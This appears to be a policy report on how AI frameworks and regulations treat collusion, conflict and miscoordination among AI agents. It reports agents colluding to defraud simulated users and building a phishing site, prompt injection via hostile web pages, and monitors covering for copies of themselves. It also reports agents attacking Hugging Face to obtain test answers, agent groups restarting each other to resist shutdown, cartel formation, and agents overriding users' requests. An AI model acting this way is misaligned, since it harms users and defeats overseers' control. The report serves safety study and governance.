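### A fraud ring of ten agents

Shanghai AI Lab defines collusion as secret collaboration between AI agents to get around the rules or aims of a system's designer. The agents may exchange messages or watch and imitate one another. The definition would cover a pricing cartel and a monitor that protects a copy of itself, but the lab tested only collusion to commit fraud.

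The experiment simulates a social network of 110 agents. A hundred play ordinary users with their own personalities and biases, and all of these run on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B. The other ten are fraudsters, which run on the model under test and aim to make as much money as they can. Every agent can post and comment in public, send private messages and transfer simulated money. The laboratory chose 28 kinds of fraud, such as romance and investment scams, and prepared five posts for each.

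In a typical scam, a fraudster posts an attractive offer, draws an interested user into a private chat, builds trust over several messages, and then asks for a transfer. The fraudsters can also write to one another, but they do not have to cooperate. Before acting, each can read its earlier messages with its accomplices and decide whether to take their advice, and it can ask them for help during a scam. The fraudsters cannot see or change the other agents' instructions, and they have no special access to the platform.

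The laboratory measured how many of the 100 users lost money and how many private conversations between a fraudster and a user ended in fraud. The table gives the results for nine of the 18 models.

| Model running the fraudsters | Users defrauded, out of 100 | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 76.5% |
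| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 did by far the most damage. Its lead fraudster told accomplices to pose as relatives or officials, which made an offer look more credible or urgent. The accomplices suggested tactics of their own, discussed how much a victim trusted them, and adjusted their replies accordingly. Some agents designed a phishing website, although they had been told to produce only text.

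The Llama models and the older Qwen models could start private conversations but never got any money from them. Their few victims had paid in response to a public post. These models probably defrauded few users more from lack of skill than from good behaviour. The laboratory's safety score is the share of users who kept their money, so it does not distinguish models that fail at fraud from models that refuse to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused when the harm was obvious, but it still defrauded more users than any model except DeepSeek-R1.

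The laboratory concludes that more capable models are better at harmful collaboration, but its results support this only loosely. OpenAI's o4-mini had some of the best scores on the laboratory's general ability tests, but it defrauded six users, the same number as Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Every result is a whole number of victims out of 100, which suggests that the laboratory ran the simulation once per model.

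### How much the cooperation added

In a follow-up experiment, the laboratory ran DeepSeek-R1 but stopped the fraudsters from sharing information or coordinating. The number of victims fell from 41 to 17, and the share of private conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. The model and the number of fraudsters (ten) were the same, so cooperation probably accounts for most of the difference, and testing the agents only separately would have understated the harm.

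Few of the companies' documents contain a comparison like this. Meta made one for hacking and found that separate attempts did better than a team. Fraud may be different because a victim is more likely to believe an offer when several apparently independent people vouch for it.

The laboratory also enlarged the network to 1,100 agents, of whom 100 were fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3. The larger ring defrauded users more slowly at first, reaching 7.4% of them after 50 rounds, compared with 13% in a network of the original size. After 100 rounds it had nearly caught up, having defrauded 16.5% (165 of 1,000 users) compared with 18%.

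These results count as "tested" for harm. They are mainly evidence of what a criminal could do with a group of agents, because the fraudster agents started with a shared malicious goal. In Anthropic's pricing game, by contrast, agents formed a cartel although each had been told only to maximise its own profit. The victims were also copies of one Alibaba model, and real people may be more or less suspicious than the model. The laboratory acknowledges that real platforms have identity checks and other obstacles that the simulation left out.

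### Why collusion has no zone

Collusion is the only one of the seven areas that the summary table marks "N/A" instead of assigning a zone. Shanghai AI Lab classes it as a systemic risk. The framework's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, attributes such risks to a mismatch between AI and existing social, economic and institutional arrangements. The laboratory argues that a threshold based on a model's capabilities could not fully represent a risk that also depends on people and society.

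This has some merit. If a bank delayed every transfer to a stranger by a day, the same ten agents might find far fewer victims. But persuasion also depends on society, since people who expect manipulation are harder to manipulate, and the laboratory still put most models in the yellow zone for it. Its method is also supposed to consider a model's surroundings. The laboratory could still set an incomplete threshold and interpret it carefully, as it did for self-replication, where it set a yellow line while warning that its simulated computer cluster differed from real ones.

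It could do the same with the fraud network. For example, a model might enter the yellow zone if cooperation at least doubled the number of victims and more than ten users lost money. The second condition would exclude a model that went from one victim to three. DeepSeek-R1 would have easily met both conditions, which would have given its developer a reason to add safeguards before release.

The laboratory currently keeps collusion on its list but sets no boundary for it and states no consequence. On the scale used in this report, collusion is classed as "tested" but not "tracked".

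### Agents on a social network of their own

In February 2026 the laboratory updated its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), revising five of the seven areas. Collusion stayed on the list, but the laboratory did not repeat the fraud experiment, so it has no results from that experiment for newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.

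Two of the new tests concern AI systems that influence one another. In the first, ten recent models tried to change the opinions of other models. Reasoning models were much better at this than earlier generations. The laboratory also developed a way to train models to resist, which reduced the change in opinion by up to 62%.

For the second, Liu and colleagues sent agents to Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents similar to Reddit. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant that can run commands and browse the web. An OpenClaw agent keeps its core instructions in a file called SOUL, which it can rewrite. The researchers wanted to know whether agents would change their own instructions after talking to other agents, and whether this would make them easier to attack.

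The experiment lasted 48 hours and used four models: MiniMax-M2.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3. Each agent started with a SOUL file that encouraged low, medium or high caution. The weaker models read and discussed posts without changing their files. The more advanced models often changed them, MiniMax-M2.1 most of all. Agents that started with high caution mostly did not change theirs.

The laboratory then gave all four models the file that a medium-caution MiniMax agent had rewritten, and attacked them with 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive instructions, such as a fake patient portal that requested the agent's access key.

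| Model | Successful attacks with the original file, out of 30 | With the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

Contact with other agents had apparently made the MiniMax agent's instructions safer, probably because of what it read on Moltbook. Of the site's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, and Liu and colleagues think that people had interfered heavily with the site's content. On a site full of tips for pushy selling, an agent might have rewritten its instructions for the worse.

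The result also does not fully support the laboratory's conclusion that such self-modification preserves safety. All four models used a file that one agent had written, so for three of them the experiment shows only that a cautious agent's notes can help another model. Two models improved by a single attack, which could easily be chance. The experiment still rates as "tested" for harm, though indirectly, because the attacks came from prepared pages rather than from other agents.

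On Moltbook, OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including logs, notes and changes to program code. Someone who checked only an agent's messages could miss an idea that it had picked up from a post and written into its code. This is relevant to Anthropic's argument that harmful ideas would spread only through text that people or monitors can read.

### Version 2.0 and the Chinese developers

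The framework has since reached version 2.0. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, published a companion to it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the yellow and red lines of version 2.0. The red lines it lists concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, so there still does not appear to be a red line for collusion.

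The companion ties each zone to a release decision. A developer can publish the full weights of a green model. It should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, and it should suspend the release of a red one. Release decisions matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

Tse and colleagues leave systemic risks out of their list of dangers, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. They promise to add these risks if the evidence changes. The fraud experiment gives some reason to doubt their argument for collusion. Its most successful ring ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. A criminal who downloads such a model can run ten copies without any provider noticing that they work together. But the Llama models are also open, and they did little harm.

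They do mention one danger that involves many AI systems. If a few open models underlie a large share of the world's applications, a flaw in one can make many applications fail together, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a fix. This resembles OpenAI's old example of banks that all consult GPT-4, and it rates as "discussed".

Z.AI therefore has a clear link to the Shanghai framework. It also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, much as the companion recommends for the yellow zone. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The company said it did this because the model could be used in both helpful and harmful ways. It did not cite any risk from agents interacting.

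The link is weaker for Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models appear in the laboratory's reports only as test subjects. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered Moonshot's limits on cyberattacks by its Kimi models and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating to earn rewards. Both can apply to a single agent. Alibaba's cloud division contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which counts systems of several agents as frontier AI, but the text does not represent its contributors' views. These sources don't show whether the three companies report tests of interaction between agents in their own model documents, so they receive no grade here.

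Shanghai AI Laboratory may eventually influence these companies through national standards. In March 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, its director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, the main body that drafts China's standards in this field. If the laboratory set a yellow line for collusion, it would be well placed to propose that line as a national standard.

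## The EU Code of Practice and other outside rules that name interaction between AI systems

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of serious harm. Developers that sign the Code agree to consider both when they look for dangers in their most advanced models, but they do not have to set a threshold for either. OpenAI's public document for complying with the Code does not mention collusion or conflict between AI systems.

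### What signatories have to write down

The Code, drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

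In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral among its signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI were not listed.

The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, was due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* (2025). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission could have used these powers on any model.

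The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write two main documents. The first is a safety framework, in which the company must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add at each level of risk, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

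The second is a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. In it, the company justifies its decision to proceed, describes how it identified the risks, and gives the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The company must also describe how it uses the model in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A company that has one copy of its model monitor another would therefore have to tell the AI Office so, and the Office could then ask how the company knows the monitor is reliable.

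Signatories publish only summaries of both documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### The four items on other AI systems

An appendix to the chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk. These include capabilities (such as hacking), propensities (things a model tends to do) and affordances (things its surroundings allow it to do). Four of the listed sources concern other AI systems. The examples in the table are the author's.

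| Wording in the Code | Listed under | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" | Propensities | A monitor ignores sabotage by a copy of itself |
| "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" | Propensities | Two agents keep undoing each other's changes to a program |
| "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | Affordances and other sources | An orchestrator can start subagents |
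| "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | Affordances and other sources | A traveller's agent writes to an airline's agent |

The two propensities cover miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues described a few months earlier. The Code doesn't define them, so a company has to decide for itself whether, for example, two pricing agents that match each other's prices without exchanging messages are colluding.

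Elsewhere, the Code lists "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" as one example of a safeguard. These could include ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A shop's agent might use them to check whose agent it is bargaining with. Signatories do not have to adopt these techniques.

The Code's testing rules could also apply to teams of agents. Signatories must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the software around it and the tools it can reach. If a company plans to sell its model as an orchestrator with subagents, it should therefore test the model in that role. But the tests may cover the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" means a company could measure only the team's capabilities.

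### Considering a source and setting a threshold

A signatory to the Code identifies risks in three steps. It lists the large-scale harms that its model could cause, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic risks. It then needs criteria for when each systemic risk is acceptable, usually a set of levels that the Code calls tiers. The signatory considers collusion at the second step, as a possible cause of a larger harm, but tiers apply only to the risks it judges systemic at the third.

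CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It adds that they must also look at sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities.

Suppose a company uses one copy of its model to write security software and another to review it. Under the Code, the company has to consider whether the reviewer might collude with the writer to hide faults. If it concludes that this could contribute to a loss of control, it needs a tier for loss of control, but not for collusion. The company must define that tier by what the model can do, such as evading a monitor during a week of work. It may also include a propensity in the definition, such as how often the reviewer approves planted faults.

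Collusion or conflict could get its own threshold if a company judged it to be a separate systemic risk. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses that use the model. Price collusion would probably fail the first condition, because simple pricing software already seems capable of it. A better candidate is a conflict in which thousands of purchasing agents flood suppliers with repeat orders, much as Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue. But each company makes this judgement about its own product and has little reason to add to its list of systemic risks.

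The Code is stricter than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about dangers that are hard to measure, such as collusion against oversight. Under the Code, a company that identifies an additional systemic risk but finds risk tiers unsuitable for it must keep the risk on its list and define another criterion for when the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, a change in a model's behaviour can also prompt a new assessment, even if the model has become no more capable. A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier justification no longer holds, and the Code lists a material change in the model's propensities as an example of such grounds. An update that made agents much more aggressive towards one another could therefore require an updated report, even where Google DeepMind's own framework would not require a reassessment.

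### What compliance could look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document written as if by a developer that wants to follow the Code. In the August version, the propensities the developer considers when selecting risks include "colluding or conflicting with other AI systems", and the affordances it considers include "interactions with other AI systems". The wording is close to the Code's but omits miscoordination, which the Code includes.

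The imaginary developer also promises to explain in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. The Code requires this explanation only in the report to the AI Office. If real developers made the same promise, readers could tell whether a company had examined a risk and dismissed it or had never thought about it.

The example below, invented for illustration, applies this approach to the reviewing arrangement described above.

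> *Model card for "Heron 3" (invented)*
>
> *Source of risk.* We considered collusion with other AI systems.
>
> *Why it is relevant.* One copy of Heron 3 reviews code that another copy wrote.
>
> *Test.* We planted 1,000 faults. The reviewer approved 31 of the 500 we attributed to another copy of Heron 3 and 12 of the 500 we attributed to a human programmer.
>
> *Decision.* We include collusion in our scenario for loss of control. A person now checks every change to our security software.

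This entry would give the AI Office something specific to question. It would count as "tested" for harm but not as "tracked", because the company has responded to one result without committing to a limit for the next model. The Code doesn't require such a limit.

METR's draft has no such limit either. It contains example tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, AI research and sabotage, and none depends on how a model behaves towards other AI systems. The closest is the sabotage tier, which a model reaches if it could, among other things, subvert the company's monitoring or cause later AI systems to be misaligned. Before using such a model internally, the developer must automatically monitor its written reasoning and watch the tools it might misuse, "including other models". This would help if an agent tried to recruit a second model, but the draft's example safeguards don't include a check on whether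 the automated monitor is colluding with the agent.

METR did not intend the draft as an ideal. When it revised the draft in November 2025 to account for California's law, it added that it did not believe the draft reduced risks to acceptable levels. In the revised version, the developer runs quick tests at set points, such as before it gives a model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. Under such a rule, letting a model start subagents for the first time could be a reason to test it again.

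### What the signatories published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is both the company's public summary for the Code and its framework under California's law. It covers the four risks the Code specifies. It does not repeat the Code's items on collusion, miscoordination or conflict, and it describes no test for them, so it rates as "absent" on interaction between agents.

Its tiers for loss of control describe one model at a time. At the second of three tiers, a model works about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection", even if a monitor reads its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it has escaped human control. Both tiers assume that the monitor accurately reports what it finds. If a monitor instead hid an agent's actions, the two could defeat the company's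 oversight even though neither had reached the second tier.

OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model". Since the Code counts other AI systems as tools, this could include an orchestrator with subagents, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it does.

OpenAI also describes the rule on updates more narrowly than the Code does. A signatory normally has to update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months. One exception covers models whose "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed, but OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities that have not materially changed. The Code lists collusion and conflict under propensities, so OpenAI's version, read literally, would let it skip the update for a model that had become more inclined to collude but no more capable. OpenAI may just be summarising loosely, and the Code's wording would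 take precedence for a signatory.

Anthropic published its equivalent, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 and described it as covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added harmful manipulation to this description and said that the framework served California's law "and other regulatory requirements". The listed risks don't include interaction between AI systems, so the framework probably has no separate threshold for it. It could still cover collusion in its analysis of sabotage, as Anthropic's risk reports do, so the list alone doesn't justify a grade of "absent".

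Like xAI's framework, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents keep close to the Code's four specified risks. This is understandable, because a company has to assess those risks and set tiers for them, which makes them obvious headings, while it can cover a source of risk such as collusion in a few lines of a confidential report. The two companies may well have told the AI Office more about collusion than they have told the public.

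They may also have had little to report. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* found that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not specify how the company would look for new areas of risk before releasing a model, although Anthropic had other programmes that might reveal them. The Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, but a company that runs such tests only on single agents is unlikely to discover how its agents behave in a group.

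### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

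The definition doesn't mention interaction between AI systems, but it can apply to harm that several systems cause together. If agents from two companies together shut down a hospital network and many patients died, each company's model could have materially contributed to the deaths. The definition covers only single incidents, so it excludes harms that accumulate slowly. For example, thousands of pricing agents could overcharge shoppers by billions of dollars over a year without any single incident approaching the threshold.

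New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The bill the legislature had passed in June did not name interaction between AI systems either. It covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled", starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. "Materially enabled" would also cover a model that was only one of several causes. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments to bring the bill closer to California's law.

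These definitions determine which disasters count, but they do not require a developer to look for collusion or conflict as a cause. California does make published frameworks binding on large developers, so a company that set a maximum rate of collusion in its framework would be legally required to stay within it.

So it matters which document contains the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy alongside the one they wrote for regulators. OpenAI mentions collusion with oversight models in its voluntary Preparedness Framework but not in the document it designates as its framework under California's law. Anthropic also calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and its most detailed public discussion of collusion is in the risk reports it publishes under that policy.

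### Guidance from Australia and Singapore

Governments have also begun to publish advice on groups of agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) warns organisations that their agents will increasingly interact with those of customers, partners and suppliers, some of them unknown, and that these interactions can cause failures. The advice is for organisations that deploy agents, which often know more than the developer about which other agents theirs will encounter but can't retrain the model.

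In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a list of research priorities and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) names ten principles for agents, the sixth of which is "Multi-Agent Stability". Others are more familiar, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The main report also calls for adversarial tests of several agents working together and for monitoring of groups of agents after release.

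The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, who took part as individuals, and their employers have not promised to follow the principle. Casper and Mindermann describe the Consensus as "not a policy document" and acknowledge that practices for multi-agent systems are less settled than those for some other principles and still need research. The Consensus does raise the subject, but a developer could reasonably say that it is too early to turn this principle into a threshold.

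The principle could still gain some force in Europe. Signatories of the Code have promised to keep their frameworks at the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives that it endorses for this purpose. If the AI Office endorsed the Singapore work, signatories would have to consider it when they next identified risks, but they could still decide that interaction between agents did not need a tier.

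## Outside criticism of the omission and the replies to it

In August 2026, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation complained that system cards contain almost no tests of agents interacting. Later experiments support his concern. Teams of Claude agents wrote less safe software than a single agent did, and agents working for different people interfered with one another. Developers have good replies to some of this criticism but have published few of them.

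### Anderson's claim about system cards

In his post of 26 August, Anderson named only two exceptions, Vending-Bench Arena and the basic performance tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Taken literally, this was wrong, because the table lists six earlier documents with such a test. It also lists one that OpenAI published eight days after his post.

| Document | Date | What the models did | Harm the developer looked for |
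|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 system card | February 2025 | One played a con artist and another its target | Handing over money or saying a codeword |
| Claude Opus 4 system card | May 2025 | Two copies talked freely | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | February 2026 | A team searched the web | None |
| Muse Spark safety report | April 2026 | An AI attacker questioned other models | Helping with harmful requests |
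| Muse Spark Contemplating safety report | June 2026 | A team answered questions together | Harm to people from the team's answers |
| GPT-5.6 system card | July 2026 | An AI attacker wrote misleading instructions | Obeying them |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | A model read a simulated message board | Obeying strangers' instructions |

A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Whenever the developers in the table tested for harm between models, they had cast one model as the attacker or planted the bad messages themselves. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and misled its rivals without being told to. As of August, the Arena was the only test in these cards in which agents harmed others during ordinary work. The Astra card did not change this, but the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 may have, since one of its sections is apparently about swarms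 of agents.

### Why a group can be less safe than its members

Anderson's main argument is that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group can lack the good properties of its members. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. This could happen if three agents each stop when told to, but each also restarts any other agent that stops responding, to keep a service running. Someone who switched them off one at a time would never get all three to stay off.

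The ability to refuse harmful requests may also not carry over from a single agent to a group, because a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it. When GTG-1002, the hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, split its spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, no Claude agent had a clear reason to refuse its part. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed for the same reason. The campaign is good evidence that refusals can fail in a group, but weaker evidence about how agents treat one another, because the harmful intent came from people.

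Anderson also suspects that groups that form by themselves will have more ambitious goals than the average agent. An agent with a modest goal can often reach it alone, while one that needs a lot of computing power or access has more reason to recruit others. If he is right, tests of a typical agent would underestimate the danger from such groups. He concedes that the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents looked for help mainly when they were stuck, which fits his theory, but when they attacked Hugging Face as a group, their goal was only to get the answers to a test.

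These arguments show that a group of agents could be less safe than its members, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens and how large the difference is.

### Teams that wrote less safe software

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

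The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, because no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 people already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. In the team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers could not message one another.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model, so a few bad runs probably don't explain the largest gaps.

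The other programming job was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A hospital that had seen only these results might have made the serious mistake of picking Mythos Preview as the safest model for a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others are around. Agents in teams were less likely to try out the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams did, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

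That may overstate the effect, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Adding a group chat sometimes helped, but having agents review one another's code mostly did not, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written list of safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's code. Safety therefore depends on how a customer organises a team as well as on the model, and a developer could publish advice on this with each release.

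Some of this criticism comes from people close to the developers. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. The study builds on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues warned on Anthropic's research blog that individually trained agents can still misbehave as a group.

### Agents that serve different people

In the sepsis experiment, every agent worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. It compares one agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could communicate with each other, across 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

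| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

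In another set of scenarios, agents made a group order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of them. In at least 65% of team runs, an agent also overrode the request, for example by adding food the user had declined.

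Larger teams often did worse because many agents did nothing. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents overstepped by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer that measured only how much work the group finished could therefore mistake a conflict for good teamwork.

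A single agent is a demanding comparison because it sees every request, and strangers with competing interests may not want to share an agent. Most of the failures were also ordinary miscoordination, far from catastrophic. But they occurred in models from several companies and in situations that customers could easily create.

### What reviews of the frameworks score

Reviews of safety frameworks put little pressure on companies to address problems from interaction between AI agents. Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies' frameworks low scores, but none of their 65 criteria concerns such interaction. The criterion for covering known risks includes cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so a framework could get full marks on it without mentioning a second agent.

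Another criterion is whether a company justifies leaving a risk out. OpenAI scored highest, at 50%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Few companies explain such omissions, so outsiders have to infer why interaction between agents has no threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is a synthesis of research rather than a scorecard, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. It has no separate chapter on multi-agent settings, but the Gradient Institute, which wrote the August guidance for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits it with finding that interactions between agents add to the risks each agent poses alone.

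### The case for testing models one at a time

A developer could reply that groups of agents don't need separate tests because every action by a group is an action by some model in it. On this view, if each model is honest, careful and unwilling to follow bad instructions from other agents, the group should behave well too.

Meta made a limited version of this argument when it treated its single-model hacking tests as a cautious upper estimate of what a team could do. Anthropic partly relies on similar reasoning when it argues that its models probably have no lasting harmful goal for their copies to pursue together. The general version of the argument is a reconstruction, because no developer argues in its documents that single-model tests are enough for every kind of group.

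Some evidence supports this view. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent in the clinic better instructions, such as not to put off urgent patients. The best set raised the success rate of teams of Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's 84.3%. On OpenAI's simulated message board, GPT-6 Astra never followed the improper instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol had often obeyed. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

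So developers can often fix a group by changing its members, but they first have to find the problem, and single-model tests can miss it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a clear example. Groups of nine agents shared two services and could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Before choosing, all the agents in some groups saw the same number, while agents in other groups saw different numbers. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Gemini model, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups' results differed markedly.

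Suppose nine agents each pick the larger service two-thirds of the time. If they choose independently, six will pick it on average, which is what the group needs. If they all react to the same number in the same way, all nine will pick the same service. Testing one agent at a time would give the same result in both cases.

### Whether existing categories already cover the harm

Developers could also reply that a framework should focus on outcomes. A blackout does the same damage whether one agent or fifty caused it, and no framework could list every possible cause. GTG-1002's campaign fits easily into a category for cyberattacks, so covering it doesn't require a separate category for groups of agents.

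Developers have adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic addresses collusion in its analysis of sabotage, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could cover a team of agents. The claim that these categories cover every serious harm from a group of agents is again this report's reconstruction of the developers' position.

The approach works only if developers apply the categories to groups. OpenAI already had a cybersecurity category when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but had defined the thresholds by what one model could do. Anthropic goes further in its sabotage analysis by examining whether one copy of Claude would cover for another.

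Less extreme harms are a problem for this reply too. A program that misses sepsis cases is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, and one hospital's mistakes would not cause the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. A developer could fairly say that safety frameworks are for catastrophes and leave the sepsis problem out of them. That reason would not apply to system cards, which already cover everyday problems such as factual errors and bias.

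### The lack of an accepted measure

Developers acknowledge that some of these risks are hard to measure. OpenAI requires a reliable test before it will track a risk, and Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that a capability threshold could not fully represent collusion. Anthropic says much is uncertain about how agents will interact at scale.

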